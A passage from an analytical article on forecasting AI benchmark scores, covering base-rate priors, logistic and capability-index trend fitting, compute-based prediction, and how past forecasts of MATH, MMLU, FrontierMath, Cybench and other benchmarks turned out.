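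If the practical ceiling were 90%, closing 65% of the gap would take the best score to 74%, not 81%. Giving the two possibilities equal weight puts the median at about 78%. The other adjustments roughly cancel out near the median, but strong competition makes a year with almost no progress less likely than the seven old cases suggest. A reasonable forecast for October 27, 2027 is therefore a 5th percentile of 52%, a median of 78% and a 95th percentile of 94%.

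### Is such a wide prior worth having?

A 90% interval from 52% to 94% is wide but still informative. A forecaster who knew nothing would spread the probability evenly. For MATH in 2021, an even spread from 6.9% to 100% gives a 54% chance of reaching 50% and a 21% chance of reaching 80%. The five benchmarks available at the time gave much lower chances, 15% and 1%.

We can use a scoring rule to check whether a wider prior gives better forecasts. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The score is never positive, and closer to zero is better. Suppose one forecaster always gives a large jump a 15% chance and another always gives it 1%.

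| | Score at 15% | Score at 1% | Advantage of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump happens | ln 0.15 = −1.897 | ln 0.01 = −4.605 | +2.708 |
| No jump | ln 0.85 = −0.163 | ln 0.99 = −0.010 | −0.152 |

If jumps happen with frequency *f*, the wider forecast has the better average score when

2.708*f* > 0.152(1 − *f*)

which means when *f* is more than 0.1525/2.8605, or about 5.3%. One jump makes up for almost eighteen years without one.

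Three of the thirteen benchmarks, or 23%, gained more than 40 points in their first year. If half of all new benchmarks never get a new record, that share falls to 12%, which is still more than twice the break-even point.

A wider prior isn't always better. By the same arithmetic, raising the probability of a jump from 15% to 50% helps only if jumps happen more than 31% of the time, which the record doesn't support. Forecasters also sometimes overshoot, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses.

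### Has the field changed too much?

The opposite objection is that the record is useless because AI development has no stable past to draw on. Some critics argue that a reliable forecast needs either a representative reference class or a model of what drives progress. On this view, old benchmarks will mislead forecasters once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI.

Fitting a t-distribution to only the five main-sample benchmarks from 2016 to 2022, and comparing it with later ones, gives a partial test of the prior. The fitted distribution has a mean log-odds gain of 1.23 and a 90% interval with an upper end of 3.70. Of the seven later benchmarks with a log-odds gain, six fall inside the interval and ARC-AGI-2 is above it. That is about as many as a 90% interval should contain, even though reasoning models and coding agents arrived in between. But six of the seven gained more than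 the mean, so the centre of the distribution was too low. The old median gain in points, 27.1, held up better, with four of the eight later benchmarks above it and four below.

Newer results give the critics more evidence. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was under 1% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. By late October, according to a news report by EconoTimes (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation had recorded scores for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% with one adapted to the model's provider. Even the rise to the lower score, which took about seven months, is larger in log-odds than any in the sample.

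Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier followed a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's models went from under 10% in early 2026 to 88%, partly on a corrected version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98%.

People notice benchmarks like these because their scores rose so fast. These cases justify shifting the prior upward and giving very large jumps more weight, but they don't provide an alternative forecast. A forecast based on what drives progress would still need numbers, most obviously from how scores have responded to better AI models in the past.

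A forecaster who takes the objection seriously can put a probability on it. Before any adjustment for the ceiling, the t-distribution gives a 19% chance that the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 will reach 90% within a year. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress will speed up enough to make that certain. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 19% + 20%, or 35%. Someone who disagrees can dispute the 20%, which is more useful than arguing about whether the past is relevant at all.

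## Updating the prior when the first results arrive

The prior gives the same forecast for every benchmark with the same launch score. Once several models have been tested on a new benchmark, a forecaster can start to tell whether its scores are likely to rise quickly or slowly by looking at how they change over time and how far strong models outscore weak ones on the same day.

### Fitting a curve to one benchmark

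Scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. The simplest curve with this S shape is the logistic curve, which is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *k*(*t* − *t*₀)

Here *p* is the score at time *t*, *k* is the rise in log-odds per year, and *t*₀ is the date when the score reaches 50%. Two results are enough to fit the line, but the line is nearly useless if both scores are low.

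Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. The best system gets 6 right at launch, and a newer one gets 10 right six months later. The log-odds rise by 1.06 a year, and at that rate the score reaches 50% about 3.3 years after launch. But two runs of the same model can easily differ by a question or two, and the table shows how much that changes the estimate.

| Right answers at launch, then after six months | Rise in log-odds per year | Forecast for month 18 | Reaches 50% after |
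|---|---|---|---|
| 7, then 9 | 0.52 | 7% | 6.3 years |
| 6, then 10 | 1.06 | 13% | 3.3 years |
| 5, then 12 | 1.82 | 28% | 2.0 years |

A third low score from month three wouldn't help, because the middle of three evenly spaced points has no effect on the slope of the best-fitting line.

Scores near the middle of the scale are far more informative. If the systems had got 60 and then 100 questions right, the forecast for month 18 would be 84%. Changing both counts by two questions would move it only to 81% or 87%.

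Low scores also don't show where the ceiling is, because a curve that levels off at 50% looks almost the same at first as one that levels off at 100%.

Real scores also move in jumps. A line fitted to MATH scores would have been flat for the first fifteen months, because the launch score was the only one available. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), web search raised the best score from 8.0% to 26.6% in about ten days. A line through those two points reaches 50% a week later, but no system reached 50% until December.

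### One scale for models and benchmarks

A new benchmark has little history, but the models tested on it have usually taken many other tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use those other results to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model *m* gets a capability, C_m. Each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The expected score is

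score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the formula that converts log-odds to a score. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.

Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI-1 with WeirdML, a test of machine learning programming. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI-1 and 0.08 for WeirdML. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must therefore gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI-1 and about 35 on WeirdML. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes eleven months on ARC-AGI-1 and two and a half years on WeirdML, whereas a base rate would predict the same gain for both.

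Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method needs models scored on both easy and hard benchmarks to connect the two.

Even with enough overlap, the scale has no natural zero or unit. For example, adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They then used a program to find the other values that brought predicted scores closest to real ones. The program used no data on release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

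The equation's typical error was about 10 percentage points. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% worked as well as the S-curve, so the data don't show that the logistic shape is correct. Some errors followed a pattern. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

To forecast, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models that set a new capability record at release. The line rose 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) on their original scale, or about 13 points a year on the index. They tested the approach by using only data from before September 2024 to predict the following year, and the prediction was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a difficult cutoff, just before the first reasoning models came out, but this was a single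 test and they did not report the size of the error.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested similar methods more systematically. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they repeatedly fitted each method to the older models and predicted the best scores in the next group. Some methods predicted the score directly from the release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either a rating based on people's votes between chatbot answers or a weighted combination of scores on other benchmarks. The table gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

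| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through chatbot ratings | Through combined scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

Using combined scores as an intermediate step cut the error of a date-based forecast by a third. However, some test periods lasted only two months, so errors over a full year are probably larger.

Pimpale and colleagues also made real forecasts for January 2026, using chatbot ratings because those were available for nearly every leading model. They predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The best scores around that time were about 81% and 82%, so the SWE-bench Verified forecast was about 6 points too high and the Cybench forecast was about 16 points too low.

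### A worked example

On launch day, a forecaster has results from only one date, but they can come from models of different ages and abilities. The older models' scores then substitute for the missing earlier results.

Suppose a new benchmark of 200 open questions came out in June 2026 with these scores. The scores are invented, but the capability values are real and come from Epoch AI's index.

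| Model | Capability | Score on the new benchmark | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 8% | −2.44 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 15% | −1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 19% | −1.45 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 30% | −0.85 |

The best-fitting line through the log-odds rises 0.124 per index point, which is the benchmark's slope. It crosses zero at 169.5, which is its difficulty. If the best capability rises by 14 points in a year, it will be 176.5 in June 2027, and the expected score is

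σ(0.124 × (176.5 − 169.5)) = σ(0.87) = 70%

This forecast has three main sources of error, given here in log-odds: uncertainty about future capability (about 0.4), uncertainty about the slope (about 0.4), and the equation's usual misses (about 0.5). Together they come to 0.75 (the square root of the sum of their squares), which gives a 90% interval from about 41% to 89%. The launch-day scores narrow the forecast considerably, since the base rate alone, widened for dependence, gives an interval from 30% to 98%, with a median of 76%.

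A curve fitted to low launch scores can forecast poorly, as HLE shows. GPT-4o, Grok 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on it at launch. Fitting the curve to these scores and the index values of the models' late-2024 versions gives a slope of 0.083 and a difficulty of 171.7. By the end of the benchmark's first year, the best capability was 155.1. The curve predicts a score of 20% at that capability, but the best score without tools was 41%. So the forecast would have been 21 points too low even if the forecaster had known the best model's exact capability.

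The base rate does much better here. The average log-odds gain on the other eleven benchmarks in the record gives 38%. (Some of those gains came later, so nobody could have made exactly this forecast in January 2025.)

The likely cause is HLE's filter, which left the leading models' scores bunched at a few percent. A curve fitted to bunched scores is too flat and therefore overestimates the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues expected the same bias in their estimates for the newest benchmarks, on which few models had done well.

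Launch-day scores are a better guide to future progress than the base rate when several of them are above about 10% and the models differ clearly in capability. Four models with nearly the same capability index value would provide almost no information about how steeply scores rise with capability, however well they scored.

### When the pace changes

The worked example used a rise of 14 index points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for the best models since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning models also started almost 5 points above that trend.

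A forecaster who extended the older trend from September 2024 would have expected a capability of about 139 a year later, but GPT-5 had reached 150 by August 2025. On ARC-AGI-1, a capability of 139 corresponds to an expected score of 21%, and 150 to 72%. On WeirdML, the expected scores are 37% and 59%. The same error in capability therefore makes the forecast score 51 percentage points too low on ARC-AGI-1, the steeper benchmark, and 22 points too low on WeirdML.

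The size of the mistake depends on where the old trend begins. Ho and colleagues' forecast from the same month was only slightly low, because their line started with weaker models from early 2023 and was steeper. In an earlier analysis, with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

The present pace is not certain to last either. For the invented benchmark, the forecast for June 2027 would be as follows.

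| Index points gained in the year | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 6 | 47% |
| 14 | 70% |
| 28 | 93% |

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible shapes for the trend by how well each predicted later data. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best on three of the four measures. Several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well and imply much higher scores in a few years. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that companies haven't concentrated on in training. A forecaster should therefore be slower to assume 14 points a year for a benchmark unlike the mathematics and programming tests on which the speed-up is clearest.

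A change of pace is also hard to recognise while it is happening. Ho and colleagues simulated data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, and their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also falsely detected a change in 38% of simulations where the pace had stayed the same. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method then detects a change. Even if the method never misses a real change, the chance rises only to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%.

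That question is open in December 2026. In November, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. Its trend for reasoning models, fitted to data from before September, projected about 168 by then, with a 90% interval that had an upper end of about 174. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. On the invented benchmark, a capability of 174 gives an expected score of 64% after five months, compared with 46% on the trend.

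### Predicting scores from compute

Before such an index existed, researchers usually predicted benchmark scores from training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) tested this by fitting curves to smaller models and predicting the scores of larger ones. Across a tenfold increase in compute, predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 points for individual tasks. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out in an average, so a benchmark that mixes many skills should be easier to predict than one that tests a single skill.

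Later studies disagree about how reliable these predictions are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data on a related method, which predicts task scores from how well smaller models predict text. The expected straight line fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), by contrast, reports that a simple formula based directly on compute predicts accuracy well.

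How far a forecast extrapolates also affects its usefulness. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful only if the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The choice of curve matters too. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict how accuracy would develop on 66 tasks, and the network outperformed logistic curves by 44%.

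These methods suit a company that is training a series of similar models and knows exactly how much compute each one used. An outsider forecasting the best score on a new benchmark usually lacks those figures, since companies no longer publish them for most leading models. The relationship between compute and capability also keeps shifting. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, though their estimates for different model families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also points out that training after the main run can change scores substantially without changing the main run's compute.

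A release date reflects some of these improvements without anyone having to measure them. That may be why dates worked better than compute in Pimpale and colleagues' best method.

### How much weight to give the trend

A forecaster with both a base rate and a trend can average them in log-odds and give more weight to the less uncertain one. If *s*_b is the spread of the base-rate forecast and *s*_t is the spread of the trend forecast, the weight on the trend is

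*w* = *s*_b²/(*s*_b² + *s*_t²)

The base-rate prior had a spread of 1.67 after widening for dependence. The trend's spread shrinks as results come in. Of the trend spreads in the table below, 0.75 comes from the worked example, 1.5 is a rough figure based on HLE, where the trend was off by 1.0 in log-odds without tools and 1.4 with them, and 0.5 is a guess.

| Results so far | Spread of the trend forecast | Weight on the trend |
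|---|---|---|
| Launch score only | No trend yet | 0% |
| Several models, all under 10% | 1.5 | 55% |
| Several models, the best at about 30% | 0.75 | 83% |
| A dozen models, many between 20% and 80% | 0.5 | 92% |

For the invented benchmark, this means 83% weight on the trend's 70% and 17% on the base rate's 76%, which gives 71%.

It's safer to keep the trend's full spread when averaging the two forecasts. Averaging would normally justify a narrower interval, but the errors in these forecasts are not independent, because a much better model would make both too low at once.

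The base rate also changes as time passes. When scores have risen quickly in a benchmark's first year, the rise has usually started early, so six months without a new record should raise the estimated chance of a slow first year.

Forecasts are much more accurate when they take the dates of past results into account. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared ways of predicting future model performance from past evaluations. On yearly data, assuming that the latest result would persist gave an average error about a third lower than averaging all past results equally. On monthly data the error was about a fifth lower, and every method that fitted a trend did better still.

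Trend forecasts fail when the pace of progress changes, or when models are better or worse at the benchmark's subject than their general capability suggests. A company that works hard on coding can raise its models' scores on a coding test much faster than their general capability rises. Forecasts can also go wrong near the top of the scale, because a curve that runs to 100% ignores faulty questions. Epoch AI corrects for this by rescaling scores on benchmarks with a known error rate, but the error rate of a new benchmark is rarely known.

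The base rate doesn't distinguish steep benchmarks from shallow ones, and it depends on which old benchmarks people happened to remember. It also predicts a typical first year even after results from ten models show that this benchmark is unusual.

Index values collected on different dates may not be comparable, even under the same name. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that Artificial Analysis had published three named versions of its composite index since 2024 and had also changed the scale at least five times without renaming it. After a change, the same models typically scored between 56% and 88% of what they had before. A forecaster who combined old and new values in one series would see a fall in capability that never happened, so all the values in a fit should come from a single download.

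## How forecasts of benchmark scores have turned out since 2022

A prior with a spread of 1.4 to 1.7 in log-odds gives much wider intervals than most forecasters use. Comparing it with the errors in past forecasts is one way to judge whether it is too wide. The 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU were far too low, but they came from only the first round of a four-year contest, and several larger projects have since collected forecasts of benchmark scores.

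### The 2023 round

After the first round, Steinhardt made his own forecasts with his research group. In July 2022, they spent an hour predicting the best benchmark scores as of June 30, 2023, and he published the predictions in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score at the time | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
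| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Where the result fell in Steinhardt's distribution | 41st percentile | 66th percentile |

Steinhardt's forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, and both results were well within the range he expected. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar and slightly more accurate.

Hypermind's forecasters did worst overall. Their distribution for MATH was narrow and contained the result, but the MMLU result fell far outside their distribution for that test. They could enter forecasts until mid-August, so they could have read Steinhardt's argument that their MMLU median was too low. Chinchilla held the MMLU record, but Minerva beat it by 75.0% to 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. Using the better of these two existing models in each area would have given 74.2%, which was higher than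 Hypermind's median for the following year. A reader pointed out under Steinhardt's post that a Google model, Flan-PaLM, reached 75.2% on its own that October.

One participant suggested that some of Hypermind's error may have come from people who entered a forecast in 2021 and never updated it. If so, the error makes the crowd look less skilled than it was.

### Which improvements Steinhardt expected

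Steinhardt had also listed where he thought gains on MATH would come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. The 69.6% came from an OpenAI team that fine-tuned GPT-4. The last column of the table gives Steinhardt's rough estimate of how many percentage points each source contributed.

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Better ways to choose among many answers | 8, possibly 25 | 0 |
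| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step working | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 4, if anyone did it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone did it | 5 |
| More training text to go with the larger model | not listed | 2 |

He overlooked that larger models usually get more training text too, which adds to the gain, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respect. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

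Steinhardt had expected the gain from step-by-step working to come mainly from better prompts. Instead, the OpenAI team had the model write solutions, kept those with the right final answer and trained the model on them. The team did this only to get solutions in a tidy format, but Steinhardt credits it with all 8 points of the gain, because a similar technique had raised another model's score on school mathematics problems from 74% to 82%.

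The zero in the first row depends partly on the contest's rules. The same team found a better way to choose among answers, which added about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the contest didn't allow. If the contest had allowed that data, the MATH result would have been near 80%, and Steinhardt's median would have been too low by about as much as Hypermind's was under the actual rules.

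On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from better general-purpose models. He estimated that scores had been rising by 1.2 points a month and expected this to slow by a quarter, to 0.9 points, but they rose by about 1.6 points a month. His median forecast was still close because he started from 74.2%, the combined score of Chinchilla and Minerva, rather than the official record of 67.5%. Starting from the record would have given 78%, about 8 points too low.

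### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Steinhardt does not seem to have published scores for the contest's last two rounds. Metaculus ran a copy of the MATH question with the same rules, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which was still unresolved after it closed in June 2025.

A separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), resolved at 94.8% on January 1, 2025. A best score can't fall, so if the two questions count the same models, the score for the contest's June 2025 round was at least 94.8%. In that case, the contest's August 2021 forecast of 52% was at least 42.8 points too low.

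*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* reports that the Metaculus median for June 2025 had reached 88% by July 2022, after Minerva's result. That was only about 7 points too low, so most of the error in the four-year forecast had disappeared once forecasters had seen one big jump.

The 2024 round is harder to check because people disagreed about whether scores achieved with code counted. In August 2023, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. One of the dataset's creators objected that many competition problems become easy if a program can try a thousand possibilities. A comment on Barnett's question had excluded such tools in early 2022, but the text of Metaculus's copy of the contest question did not rule them out.

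### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record on earlier forecasting questions. They made forecasts, argued with each other and then revised their forecasts. Most of the questions were about threats to humanity, but some were about MATH and MMLU scores in 2024.

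In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. Minerva scored 50.3% at about the time they were answering, and many of them evidently hadn't taken it into account. They raised their forecasts in the final stage, around October, when the AI experts' median for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts. The last row covers AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which they did in July 2025.

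| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters did, but they also expected less progress than occurred on all four. For the three benchmarks, the percentages are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. If so, the MATH and MMLU results fell at about the 91st and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions, just inside a 90% interval. These forecasts failed less badly than Hypermind's, but three results in the same upper tail are reason to suspect that the forecasts were too low, even though the same models produced all three.

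Steinhardt had expected the superforecasters to do worse. In 2023, he used the latest Metaculus forecasts as a stand-in for the outcomes, which were not yet known, and estimated a 50% chance that the MMLU score would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile.

The same forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

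Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The institute notes that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour simple rules, so the results aren't direct evidence about benchmarks.

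### The survey for 2025

The most useful record for new benchmarks comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. In it, 421 people predicted where measures of AI progress would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their predictions with the results.

All five benchmarks had come out within about the previous eight months, although SWE-bench Verified is a subset of an older test. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has seven open-ended machine learning tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means performance equal to that of the starting code, and a score of 1 means performance equal to that of an expert's reference solution.

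| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Several of these comparisons are imperfect. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year.

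Cybench had a wrong starting point. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain that the survey gave the best existing score as 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have predicted 72%, so the outdated figure could account for half of the 20-point error. (If the 45% result meets the usual rules, Cybench's first-year gain was also at least 27.5 points, not 17.5. This raises the median gain of the thirteen benchmarks only from 27.1 to 27.5 points.)

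Forecasters who explained their Cybench answers gave other reasons for the low number. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because doing so would attract unwelcome attention. Others said the tasks were hard, without looking at how quickly scores had been rising.

Forecasters who overestimated scores on SWE-benchVerified had plausibly argued that companies would work hard on the benchmark and that scores in the middle of the range would keep rising steeply. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores fell short of these forecasts, because it thought only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found more faulty tasks than that, which may have held scores back.

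The participants were not a typical group, since AI Digest found most of them through social media and its newsletter, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions, by a margin that could easily be chance. This gives some reason to doubt that expecting such machines early explains why the group's benchmark forecasts were higher than those in earlier exercises.

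### Before and after o3

OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score while the AI Digest survey was still open. By the count in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 participants answered before the announcement and 275 after it. (The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that worked on the survey.)

The first group's median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3 had already beaten that forecast, with a score of 24%, before 2025 began. The second group's median was about 10 points too high. The combined forecast of 40% was accurate mainly because the two errors cancelled out.

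Others also overreacted to o3. In early 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 64.7%, which was 24 points too high. Epoch AI's reviewer had written in May that scores would clearly pass 50%, and had thought 75% a reasonable forecast because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The reviewer later concluded that those labels were a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve.

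Part of this overshoot came from mixing two sources. The 24% was OpenAI's own figure, but the outcome depended on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3's highest score was 18.7%. A forecaster who added a year's progress to 24% therefore started about 5 points too high.

### Forecasts for 2026

The 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey closed on January 25 and covers the whole year, so its questions have not resolved yet. Some individual and expert-panel forecasts can already be partly checked.

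Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts in early 2026 for METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. The longest time horizon was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because progress might have sped up. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra concluded that 24 was too low. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, which is close to Cotra's original median and well inside the range from the 20th percentile (15 hours) to the 80th (about 40).

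Cotra forecast a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index of model capability by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, the extra 5 points represent about four months of progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of several hundred experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, its members predicted METR's stricter time horizon, which requires an 80% success rate. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

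The experts' median implies that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend. A single model then achieved most of the gain the experts had expected for the rest of the year. Superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

The panel's longer-range forecasts from 2025 now look less accurate. Only 23% of its experts predicted that FrontierMath scores would be near the ceiling by the end of 2030. By the summer of 2026, the best score on the corrected first three tiers was 87%.

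### Wrong medians and narrow intervals

Forecasters can get the median wrong but the interval right, or the reverse. Hypermind's forecasters got both wrong on MATH in 2022 and on MMLU in 2023.

Participants in the AI Digest survey gave much better intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 557 of their 684 valid 80% intervals (81%) contained the outcome, though the OSWorld figure may rest on an earlier resolution of 66.3%. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low, but 70% of the intervals still reached the actual score of 82%.

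The median alone is a poor measure of how good the forecasts were. Of the four benchmarks scored in percent, FrontierMath had the most accurate median forecast, but only 76.5% of the intervals contained the outcome, compared with 87.0% on SWE-bench Verified, where the median was off by 7 points.

The 81% may not be representative of all participants, because intervals were optional, fewer than half of those who answered gave a valid one, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The same participants were overconfident about AI companies' revenue, where only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the true figure.

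Disagreement between forecasters is another reason for wide intervals. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from differences between experts. A forecaster who considers the other experts equally credible should therefore roughly double the variance of their own distribution, making it about 1.4 times as wide.

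### New benchmarks and older ones

The forecasting record differs most clearly between new benchmarks and those that already had at least a year of results. The table uses forecasts made roughly a year ahead, and the two FrontierMath medians are approximate. SWE-bench Verified counts as older because it is a subset of SWE-bench, which had been out for 14 months.

| Forecast | Median | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
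|---|---|---|---|
| **Less than a year of results** | | | |
| MATH 2022, Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU 2022, Hypermind | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| FrontierMath 2025, before o3 | about 11% | 40.7% | about +30 |
| FrontierMath 2025, after o3 | about 51% | 40.7% | about −10 |
| Cybench 2025, AI Digest | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld 2025, AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| **A year or more of results** | | | |
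| MATH 2023, Hypermind | 64.1% | 69.6% | +5.5 |
| MATH 2023, Steinhardt | 73% | 69.6% | −3.4 |
| MMLU 2023, Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | +13.9 |
| MMLU 2023, Steinhardt | 82% | 86.4% | +4.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified 2025, AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error in log-odds was about 1.2 for the new benchmarks and 0.5 for the older ones. Moving SWE-bench Verified to the new group barely changes these figures. Past scores are a quite different kind of evidence, but they suggest similar spreads of 1.4 for a new benchmark (before widening for dependence) and about 0.5 for one with a dozen results.

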